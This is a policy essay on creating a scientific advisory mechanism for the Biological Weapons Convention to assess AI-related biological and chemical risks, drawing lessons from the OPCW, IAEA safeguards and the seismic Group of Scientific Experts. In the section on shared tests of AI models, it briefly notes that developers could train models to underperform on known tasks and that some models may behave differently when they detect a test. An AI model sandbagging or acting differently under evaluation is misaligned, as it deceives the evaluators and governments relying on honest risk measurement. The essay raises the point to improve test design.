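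Science has been a regular item at members' meetings since 2011, according to The Trench. BWPP's *MX2 on scientific and technological developments* (2021) describes the two days they spent on it in September 2021. At such a meeting, governments submit papers, their experts give presentations and delegations respond. This spreads information, but nobody has the job of deciding which claims are right, and the next meeting may be about something else. A delegate who wants to know whether AI has made a pathogen easier to build will hear several national views but no joint answer.

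### Three ways to organise the advice

Governments and scientific associations had proposed a more permanent arrangement well before the current talks. Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021), in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, examined how other international regimes review science, surveyed BWC members on their preferences and set out options. The Trench reported that they also estimated the cost of the alternatives. The debate has since concentrated on three designs.

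| Design | Who does the work | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Open to all states | Experts from any member that wants to send them | Depth, speed and some independence |
| Limited membership | A fixed number of experts, as on the OPCW's board | A seat for most countries |
| Hybrid | An open body discusses the evidence and a small committee reports on it | Simplicity, and some money |

Suppose a company releases software that designs proteins, and treaty members want to know whether it could help someone design a toxin. If the advisory body were open to every member, any government could send a biochemist, but it could also send a diplomat with instructions. Rich countries would send whole teams while many others sent nobody, so most of the advice could still come from a few countries. A hundred people would then have to agree on a text.

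A committee of 25 could work through the evidence properly. But more than 160 member states would have no national on it at any time, and some of them would suspect that the states represented on it had chosen the question. The OPCW can tolerate this partly because its members already accept the organisation that its scientific board belongs to, whereas a BWC committee would have to earn that acceptance on its own.

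In the hybrid, the open body would hear from everyone about the software, and the committee would then write the assessment. This would give governments a say without involving all of them in the drafting. However, both bodies would need staff, and a determined government could slow the work in either one. The hybrid is probably still the best of the three designs for this treaty, because BWC members decide by consensus and would never approve a design that excluded most of them.

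### Thirty-eight experts in Trieste

Scientists tried out the hybrid before diplomats had agreed to it. On 27 and 28 February 2024, the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, to act as the advisory body that the BWC lacks. It worked with the US National Academies and chose AI as the subject. The partnership's report on the trial is *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*.

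Like the hybrid, the trial had two stages. An online meeting in November 2023 stood in for the open body and narrowed the questions. The smaller group in Trieste then heard three briefings, on AI and the treaty, on uses of AI in South Africa such as tracking pests, and on what chatbots and biological design software could and could not do. It split into two groups, which each discussed how AI might help or harm security and international cooperation. The officers came from countries including Iran, Argentina, Uganda, Switzerland, the United States, and Trinidad and Tobago. Jonathan Forman, a former secretary of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, played the science adviser.

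The experts singled out the use of AI to design and make proteins as immediately relevant to the treaty. The same methods that produce drugs could produce toxins or prions, proteins that cause disease by making other proteins misfold. The experts wanted a temporary working group of virologists, biochemists and AI specialists to study this further. They also saw a need for continuous review of AI and for a basic guide explaining to diplomats what the various tools do.

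The experts were cautious about how far the danger had advanced. They noted that AI produces digital output, and that someone still needs a laboratory, equipment and skill to turn it into a biological weapon. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a weapon with AI. Several older agents might be easier to obtain, so too much attention to AI could distract governments from more likely threats. The experts also thought that robots would mostly change the skills a laboratory needs, not remove them, because someone has to program and repair the machines. The OPCW's working group made many similar points about chemistry two years later.

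The report records a disagreement about how AI could affect the gap between rich and poor countries. Participants said it could narrow the gap by spreading information, but also that it could widen it, since using the tools well takes money and expertise. The report explains that the hopeful discussion had left out these requirements.

The group did not try to make recommendations. It met for only two days, to see how such a body might operate, and its members had no mandate from any government, so nobody was obliged to respond to them. Near the end, Forman led a discussion of whom scientific advice is for. The participants informally endorsed the report as an accurate record of their discussion, which is a smaller commitment than vouching for advice that governments might act on.

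The trial is good evidence that experts from many countries, including Iranians and Americans, can discuss AI and biology productively and produce a readable text, but weak evidence that the hybrid would work under real political pressure. The academies chose the participants, whereas governments would nominate them in a real mechanism, and no state stood to lose anything from the findings. Attendance was by invitation at both stages, including for the body that was supposed to be open, and nobody could report who had said what.

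### Sixty working days

The Ninth Review Conference, held from 28 November to 16 December 2022, created a working group to strengthen the BWC. This was an achievement at a time when, as GCSP's *The Biological Weapons Convention* points out, the review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2023 both failed to agree on a final document. Earlier in 2022, Russia had accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, list these accusations among the events that led states to discuss verification again.

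The working group had 15 days a year for four years to discuss seven topics, from verification to finance. It also had to recommend how to set up two new mechanisms, one for reviewing science and one for international cooperation and assistance. Many diplomats treat the two as a pair that must have equal weight, so a dispute over trade or aid can hold up the science mechanism even when nobody objects to it.

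The BWC Working Group had met seven times by the end of 2025, according to its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The December 2024 session ended without agreed recommendations, which an article copied by Longterm Wiki calls "a regrettable conclusion". In August 2025 the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, presented a proposal for scientific advice based on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). Delegates had hoped to finish that year, the treaty's fiftieth in force, but they did not and added a session in February 2026.

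The draft is a hybrid. A large Review Group would report to members every year, and the Review Conference would receive a compilation every five years. A smaller Reporting Committee would have up to 25 experts, the same number as the OPCW's board, and members would pay for it through their regular dues. The draft also provides for temporary working groups, which would normally have to give 60 days' notice before meeting but could start sooner if their own members agreed.

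Delegates argued over control of the mechanism. Some wanted the experts to report only by consensus, though many of these delegates accepted that a report could set out conflicting views. Some wanted only the Review Conference to create temporary working groups, which could delay the study of a new AI tool by up to five years, while others would let the annual meeting create them. If an expert resigned, some wanted the nominating government to choose the successor. Others preferred to leave the choice to the mechanism's chair, since a seat that belongs to a government is hard to distinguish from a diplomatic post.

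In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Most of the positions he attributes to them concern the rest of the package. Russia wanted a clear separation between peaceful cooperation and help after an attack, objected to observers' right to speak, and pressed for its own proposal on military laboratories abroad. The ministers of the two countries met a week before the August 2026 session and announced closer cooperation in several forums, including this one. Countries also continued an old dispute over export licences, with some importing countries wanting the right to challenge a refusal. Developing countries raise the same grievance at the OPCW.

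The United States also made agreement harder. It was the only state to refuse text on the geographical and gender balance of the experts. It also opposed letting bodies outside the treaty pay into the fund for cooperation, which was apparently a change of policy. This would exclude the European Union, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to give money separately if the EU could not contribute.

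The August session started badly, with delegations reopening paragraphs that their own colleagues had accepted in informal talks. Meyer told them, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody". By the end of the week, members had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text, including passages settled only informally. That figure overstates their progress, because diplomats accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will accept the whole package, and if it fails, nobody has to honour any of it. The unresolved issues included the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting, which Meyer had set aside because they were so divisive.

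By December 2026 the group had used 55 of its 60 days, and it planned its last session for 7 to 11 December. The annual meeting of members, from 14 to 16 December, was to choose the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. That conference would have to establish the science mechanism. If members miss that opportunity, they will have to wait for the next Review Conference in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

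Some delegates had begun to talk privately about moving the work to another forum. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but has no article on peaceful cooperation, so nobody could insist on a matching mechanism for cooperation. This would remove the linkage but also narrow the advisers' subject, since the Protocol does not ban developing or possessing such weapons.

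### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, during these negotiations, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. He spent less than two minutes on the subject, and The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found little substance in his remarks. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, was more hopeful and urged members to stop analysing the details and use the political opening.

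Little came of the opening in 2026. In February the United States proposed that future talks on verification concentrate on the treaty's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations resisted, because other articles also contain prohibitions and some delegations wanted the promise of peaceful cooperation verified too. In August the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding". Guthrie's daily reports on the two sessions record these interventions but no American design for an AI system. Members broadly agreed that the Tenth Review Conference should set up a group on compliance and verification, which could consider such a design if one appeared.

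The US government had also reduced its own expertise. The White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of the Biden administration, but under Trump it sometimes had none working only on biosecurity, according to a Washington Post article relayed in UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026). By August 2026 a small group was analysing AI and pathogens again. That month, in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) dismissed calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

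Parts of the idea are technically reasonable. UNIDIR (2026) reports that researchers in Hamburg are training a model to detect when the "fingerprint" of bacteria in an industrial process differs from the expected one, which could mean that someone has substituted a harmful strain. The method is at an early stage, but it is meant to protect the manufacturer's secrets, whose exposure was one of the old worries about inspections. The Trieste experts thought that AI could search records for patterns of illicit purchases, though it probably could not establish the buyer's intent.

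The difficulty is getting data for the software to examine. The Hamburg method requires a sensor inside the plant, and therefore the owner's permission. AI could summarise the yearly confidence-building reports, but fewer than half the members send one, so it would provide the least information about the countries that don't. The OPCW can use AI to check declarations because its members must make them. A system that "everyone can trust" would also need to be tested by experts whom everyone trusts, so the proposal would work better with a scientific board, which BWC members have yet to create.

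### Where biology is harder, and where AI makes no difference

Biological weapons are harder to control than chemical weapons, for reasons unrelated to AI. Poisoning a city takes a large amount of a chemical, and the ingredients may show up in customs records. A living agent reproduces, so a sample too small for any inspector to find can become a large stock. Bulk purchases of its ingredients rarely look suspicious, because bacteria grow on ordinary nutrients that breweries and vaccine makers also use. It can also be hard to tell an attack from a natural outbreak.

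The BWC also has no declared industry to give inspectors a starting point. Declaring one would not solve the problem. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues that lists of pathogens and visits to facilities are increasingly inadequate against the range of possible threats. VERTIC, a verification research group, and King's College London mapped hypothetical routes to a biological weapon and found practical gaps in what the existing confidence-building measures would reveal.

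Biology has one checkpoint that chemistry lacks. Many routes to an engineered pathogen involve ordering synthetic DNA, and the companies that make it can compare each order with known dangerous sequences. IBBIS, a biotechnology safety organisation, provides an open-source tool for this. AI may weaken this screening by designing harmful proteins whose sequences don't resemble known ones, so the screening also needs expert review.

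AI raises nearly the same problem for biological and chemical weapons. A person can ask the same chatbot about a virus or a nerve agent, and in either case the answer has to work in a laboratory. In both fields, measuring the uplift takes trials like the one with 153 novices. The two treaties differ in what governments can do with the results. The OPCW's members can respond to a warning about a family of chemicals by adding it to the schedules. A BWC board that gave a similar warning about a family of toxins could recommend changes to national laws or DNA screening, but the BWC has no inspectors and no list to which the toxins could be added.

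### What the missing board has cost

Guthrie credits the BWC with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely over the past half-century as many commentators had feared. The treaty did this without a scientific board. Nobody can point to an attack that a board would have prevented, and AI has not changed this.

Some smaller losses from the lack of an advisory body are visible. When Meyer opened the August 2026 session, he cited recent reports that AI had designed viruses never seen in nature. Diplomats needed advice on whether the viruses were dangerous to people and how much the software and the scientists had each contributed. The members had no body of their own to ask, whereas the OPCW's Director-General could have referred a comparable question about a chemical to the Scientific Advisory Board that week.

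Outside groups have filled part of the gap. They include the Trieste experts, the International Science Council and RAND, which rates AI tools for biology by risk. Much of this work may be as good as what an official board would produce. But no BWC member has to read it, answer it or explain why it disagrees, and each government can pick the study it likes.

Diplomats have also lost practice in using scientific advice. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations taught them how it works. By February 2026, after the usual changes of posting, Guthrie thought that perhaps only a handful of people with that training were still representing countries in the talks. The rest were designing an advisory body without having seen one operate. A standing board would have preserved some of that knowledge.

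However, the OPCW's members have been slow to act on their own board's early advice. If the BWC had acquired a similar board in 2006, its members would probably have a better shared understanding of AI by now, but they might well have done nothing with it. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the board, because the BWC lacks an inspectorate and a substantial budget as well. There is evidence that the lack of a board has lost the BWC's members knowledge and time, but none that it has led to deaths.

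The BWC's experience mainly shows how hard it is to create such a board late. The OPCW's members agreed on terms for their board within eight months of their treaty taking effect, because the treaty required one. BWC members have spent four years on theirs, and any one of them can still block it. Governments that want a new treaty body to assess AI and chemical weapons should expect a process closer to the BWC's. This is one of the better arguments for using the OPCW's existing board.

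### One panel for both treaties

If the same AI models are relevant to both chemical and biological weapons, a single panel for both looks sensible. It could ask a developer for one set of test results instead of two, which would matter to companies that already deal with national institutes. The two treaties could also share the few people who understand both AI and laboratory work. Toxins fall under both treaties, and AI tools for designing proteins raise the same question under each. In 2021, Chatham House proposed a step in this direction: an independent technical body under the BWC that would also work with experts from related disarmament forums.

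A permanent joint panel would have serious drawbacks, though. Both memberships would have to approve it, so the consensus rule in Geneva would give each BWC member a veto over advice that the OPCW can now obtain without seeking approval. It would also bring disputes over cooperation and export licences. Chemistry might get less attention than it does today, as has already happened in the UN panel's report and the AI companies' combined thresholds. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still require its own board for everything else, including schedules and sampling.

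A joint study would keep most of the advantages. Under the current BWC draft, the new mechanism could form a temporary working group on AI, and the OPCW's Director-General could do the same. The two groups could meet together, hear from the same developers and write a common chapter on what the models can do. Chemists would then advise separately on schedules and inspections, and biologists on DNA screening and pathogens. Each treaty's members would receive their own half of the study, so a blockage in Geneva would not stop the chemical half from reaching the OPCW's members in The Hague.

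Even this depends on the Tenth Review Conference, and BWC delegates had not agreed in February 2026 whether to name the other international bodies with which their mechanism might communicate. In the meantime, the OPCW could invite biologists and biosecurity specialists into any group that continues its work on AI, though BWC delegates would have no obligation to consider that group's findings. Officials from the two treaties already share their experience. In August 2026, UNIDIR and the BWC's support unit held a discussion of the proposed mechanism that drew on the experience of the OPCW's board, and speakers advised that a report that records dissent can be more useful than one that hides it.

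## The comparison with nuclear governance

People who want an international body for AI often have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. The IAEA sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Nobody can make equivalent checks for germs under the Biological Weapons Convention. Nuclear diplomacy also produced a less famous group of earthquake scientists from both sides of the Cold War, who worked out how to detect secret nuclear tests long before their governments agreed to ban testing. Their approach probably suits AI and chemistry better than the IAEA's does.

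### Counting nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, of all its nuclear material. The five members the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they volunteer.

A country begins by declaring its nuclear material and giving the IAEA the designs of its plants. Each plant keeps accounts of its material, and the government reports any changes. Inspectors check the accounts by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and taking samples. They also leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA had about 275 inspectors, according to one of its older brochures.

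After a stocktaking, the inspectors calculate how much material is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109.8 kg, then 0.2 kg is unaccounted for, and they have to judge whether measurement error could explain it. The IAEA measures such gaps against a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors there depend heavily on their seals and cameras.

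A small group of IAEA staff evaluates the results for each country, and the agency reports every year to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. The Board can vote to find a country in breach and refer the case to the UN Security Council. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

This system works because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, require large plants to produce, and give off radiation that instruments can measure. But an inspector who counts declared material can still miss a secret stock. Iraq hid a weapons programme from the IAEA, which learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then developed the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that, for 2020, the IAEA concluded that all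 nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use. For another 103, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

Inspectors looking for undeclared activity must use judgement as well as measurement. Carlson argues in *SAGSI* that countries will trust such judgements only if they know what signs inspectors look for, accept those signs as appropriate and believe inspectors apply them consistently. An AI assessor would need the same kind of trust, because no test can prove that a model is harmless.

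### Advisers who report in private

Carlson chaired the IAEA's main group of outside experts on inspections, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, from 2001 to 2006. The agency's Director General set up the group in 1975. According to the IAEA's *SAGSI on Nucleus*, it has up to 20 members, whom the Director General selects with their governments' consent, and the full group meets twice a year. Members serve as individuals, although most work for their countries' safeguards authorities.

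The group has influenced what inspectors do. In its early years it helped turn vague legal phrases, including "significant quantity" and "timely detection", into numbers that inspectors could use. After the discovery in Iraq, it recommended many of the ideas that led to the Additional Protocol.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board publishes its reports and sends them to governments, but this group's reports are confidential, and the IAEA does not show them even to its Board of Governors. Carlson regretted that so few people could see the group's work, but thought the secrecy might be "just as well" because the Board of Governors was becoming more politicised. He also admitted that a country learned much more about how safeguards worked if one of its nationals was in the group.

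Private advice suits a group that helps inspectors. A similar group could tell the OPCW's Director-General which signs of AI misuse to look for without telling anyone how to avoid detection. Because its advice would be private, it could not give governments a common account of the risk.

The advisory group belongs to the IAEA, and the NPT has no scientific board of its own. The 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons does not require one, but its members decided at their first meeting, in 2022, to create a Scientific Advisory Group of up to 15 experts. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so it gives the group no access to the people who know most about the weapons. But the group recommended a new international study of the effects of nuclear war, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a panel to carry one out, against the votes of France, Russia and the United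 Kingdom. Evidently, advisers to a treaty that the major powers reject can still get a question onto the international agenda.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists from the Soviet Union, the United States and several of their allies met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. They generally agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground explosions were harder to identify because the shaking they cause can look like an earthquake. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that the Soviet side estimated about 20 ambiguous events a year would need an inspection on the ground, while the American side estimated 100. Each estimate suited its government, since the United States wanted many inspections and the Soviet Union wanted few. The scientists also split along national lines over instruments, theories and how to interpret data, according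 to *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998). In 1963 their governments settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal.

Experts continued to meet occasionally until 1973. Two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, then concluded that such meetings would never produce a workable system. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created what became known as the Group of Scientific Experts.

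Governments named the members. Norway's foreign ministry, for instance, asked the seismology institute NORSAR for nominations, and NORSAR put forward two experts (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*). Experts from 27 countries, including India, Pakistan and both German states, attended at least one of the first four sessions. Console does not list the Soviet Union among the countries at the opening session in August 1976, but Soviet experts had joined by the fourth session a year later.

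By March 1978 the group had designed a system in which more than 50 observatories around the world would report to international data centres over the network that weather services already used. Each station would routinely send a few measurements of every tremor, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only on request. This kept the volume of data small enough for the telex lines of the time, and countries did not have to hand over everything they recorded.

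The group then tested the design in three global trials, using mainly natural earthquakes. In 1984 stations exchanged the short measurements. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings, through experimental centres in Australia, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States. The last trial ran from January 1995 to February 2000. It used a single prototype centre near Washington, which received data and staff from more than 50 countries and catalogued 99,212 events.

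Negotiations on a complete test ban began in 1994, and the diplomats drew heavily on the group's results. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Its monitoring system was to have 337 facilities to detect seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, wrote that seismic monitoring was the most advanced of the four technologies, largely because of the group's work. He had an interest in saying so, but the other three technologies had not had a comparable 20-year programme.

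The system has worked well, detecting all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Governments were able to build it without waiting for the treaty to take effect because they had set up an interim organisation, the CTBTO, for the purpose, as VCDNP's *Governing the Atom* (2024) explains. The treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and only 35 of them had ratified it by September 2025 (CTBTO, 2025).

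### Why the group lasted

The 1958 experts advised governments that were about to negotiate, so any technical concession could weaken their own side's position. The later group had no treaty to negotiate. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) describes it as having a political mandate but a research agenda unconnected to political negotiations. Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, concluded that scientists can do such preparation even when governments have not committed to negotiating.

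Earthquakes also gave the members something neutral to study. A Soviet and an American seismologist could compare readings of the same earthquake without revealing anything about either country's weapons. The work was useful to ordinary seismology too, and two major earthquake centres used the last trial's results to improve their catalogues. Research institutes therefore had a reason to contribute staff and equipment even when a test ban looked hopeless.

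Continuity also helped. The group had long mandates and elected its own leaders. It had only two chairs in 20 years, and Ringdal was its scientific secretary throughout.

The group probably survived in part because it threatened nobody. For its first ten years it developed a system that no government had promised to use, and its work became much more relevant once the superpowers' policies changed. In August 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging the full recordings. The group had a tested design ready when this political change came, though it had not brought the change about. Much of the published history also comes from former members, who are more likely to remember the successes than the wasted sessions.

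Under the treaty, the monitoring organisation supplies data, and each member state decides whether another has broken the ban. This limits what shared science can settle. When an American official accused China of carrying out a secret test on 22 June 2020, China called the claim "outright lies". The head of the monitoring organisation said that its system had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The official alleged that China had used a technique that weakens the seismic signal, so the data did not end the argument, but they did give other governments evidence independent of both countries.

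### Shared tests of AI models

A similar group could develop tests of how much AI models help with dangerous chemistry. Governments would nominate chemists and AI testers, who would agree on a common set of harmless tasks. Each country's institute would run the tasks and report a short summary. The others could ask for a full record of the answers if a result looked odd. As with the earthquake data, most of the exchange would be routine.

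The best place to start would be models that anyone can download. Every laboratory can study the same model, just as it can study the same natural earthquake, so a Chinese institute and a British one could run the same test and compare results. If the results differed, they could look for the reason without accusing anyone. The international network of AI security institutes has already run joint tests of this kind. A group linked to the OPCW could also include China and Russia.

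The comparison is weaker for models that companies keep on their own computers. A station in Norway can record an explosion in Russia without Russia's permission, but an outsider cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Unlike the ground, a model can also change in response to testing. A company that knows the tasks can train its model to do badly on them, and some models may behave differently when they detect a test. The group would have to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly.

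Speed is another difficulty, since the seismologists took eight years to reach their first global trial. AI testers would not have to build observatories and could begin with published models within months. Their scores would still go out of date quickly, but a good method can outlast the technology it was designed for, as the principles of the 1978 seismic design did when satellite links replaced telex.

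Shared tests could therefore help governments agree on how to measure the risk, even if they could not guarantee access to every model. They would also be useful before anyone decided on new rules for AI. The main obstacle is finding governments willing to pay for years of work with no treaty in prospect. In the 1970s, several countries already had seismology institutes with their own budgets and reasons to take part. Few countries have similar institutes for testing AI in chemistry.

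### An IAEA for AI

The idea of an IAEA for AI became popular in 2023. That May, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA, with powers to inspect systems and require audits. In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho and colleagues, separated several tasks that this idea combines and described four possible bodies: a commission to build expert agreement about risks, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. The IAEA was a precedent mainly for the standards organisation.

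Supporters of an inspectorate could plausibly propose that it count specialised computer chips. Training the largest models takes thousands of these chips, which are expensive, difficult to make and concentrated in large data centres. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that with enough preparation, governments could reduce the problems of verifying an AI agreement to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed. Governments would need ways to check chips without exposing commercial or military secrets, and they would need to set up a partial system early so that they could quickly close its gaps if the politics changed.

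The inspectorate's critics object to the comparison itself. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that governments should concentrate on its particular uses. A hospital's AI and a missile's AI have little in common, so it makes sense for different regulators to oversee them. On this view, the OPCW would deal with chemical weapons and leave the rest to other regulators.

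*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker published with new co-authors in 2025, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, ranging from security features inside chips to programmes that protect whistleblowers. It acknowledges that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested. The paper is a fair answer to the claim that nobody could verify an AI treaty, but it does not answer Horowitz and Kahn's point that most uses of AI have nothing to do with weapons.

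Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. The NPT requires full inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to examine the leading countries, above all the United States and China. This is close to asking the IAEA to start by inspecting American and Russian warheads. The White House has already rejected centralised international control of AI. So far, governments have made the most progress on the first of Ho and colleagues' four bodies, through the UN's scientific panel.

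### What an inspector could not count

Even successful chip inspections would miss much of the chemical problem. The drug-discovery model that generated 40,000 candidate toxic molecules ran on a small company's own server, which inspectors monitoring giant data centres would have had no reason to visit. They might learn about a new chatbot before its release, but not about a chemist's work with a much smaller program.

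| | Nuclear material | Toxic chemicals | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | About 8 kg for plutonium | Differs greatly between substances | One copy |
| Effect of theft on the stock | It shrinks | It shrinks | None |
| Peaceful uses | Mainly power, medicine and research | Thousands of ordinary products | Almost any work with information |
| Main holders | Governments and licensed operators | Companies in most countries | A few leading companies, and anyone who downloads an open model |

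The second row weakens the analogy most. If someone steals 10 kg of plutonium, the plant's accounts no longer balance, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted models would find nothing missing. Instead of counting models, a developer can search its computer records for signs that an intruder copied one.

Chemicals are somewhere in between. The OPCW can check declared stocks of a listed substance, but no single "significant quantity" would work for both chlorine and a nerve agent. Measuring a stock also cannot show what its owner intends to do with it.

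Private companies run many nuclear plants, but governments built the first nuclear programmes and have licensed the industry closely ever since. AI companies developed their leading models largely without such licences, and governments are still deciding what the companies must disclose. The IAEA depends on national authorities that already know where nuclear material is, but few governments could give an AI inspector an equivalent list of models.

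The IAEA's search for undeclared activity is the part of its experience that transfers best. Inspectors combine satellite images, trade records, published research and their own visits, then judge the country as a whole. An OPCW team could similarly assess AI-assisted chemistry by combining model tests, suspicious purchases and reports from automated laboratories. Its conclusions would be less certain than a measurement of plutonium, so the team would need to explain its reasoning to governments especially carefully.

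### The failed conference of 2026

Strong inspections have not made members of the nuclear system better at agreeing. The NPT's 191 members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty, but failed to agree on a document for the third time in a row. The war that began with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran on 28 February dominated the meeting, as AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported.

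The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions of a final text. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), he cut a long passage on Iran to a single paragraph, which included a line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Members could not agree on it, so he did not put the document up for adoption. The United States then proposed saving the section on improving the review process. Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

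Negotiators weakened the text on AI and other subjects during the drafting. The first draft referred to keeping nuclear weapons under human control and to reducing the risks that emerging technologies create for them. Both references were gone by the fourth version, though it still called for discussion of the technologies' risks and benefits. Diplomats who need everyone's consent tend to remove specific wording that someone might object to.

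Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue also caused each of the deadlocks in 2015 and 2022, and argues that these conferences should not focus on such issues. That change may not be enough, because Chatham House sees the latest failure as a sign of wider strain and suggests that another dispute might have prevented agreement even without the one over Iran.

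The decision rule made a difference. Less than a year before the review conference, which needed consensus and produced nothing, the IAEA's Board of Governors had acted on Iran by majority vote. The OPCW's members can also vote if they cannot reach consensus. But the Board's vote did not get inspectors into the Iranian sites that the United States had bombed in June 2025, and AP reported that they still had no access when the conference ended.

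Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that the treaty's legal obligations still apply. The next review conference is in 2031.
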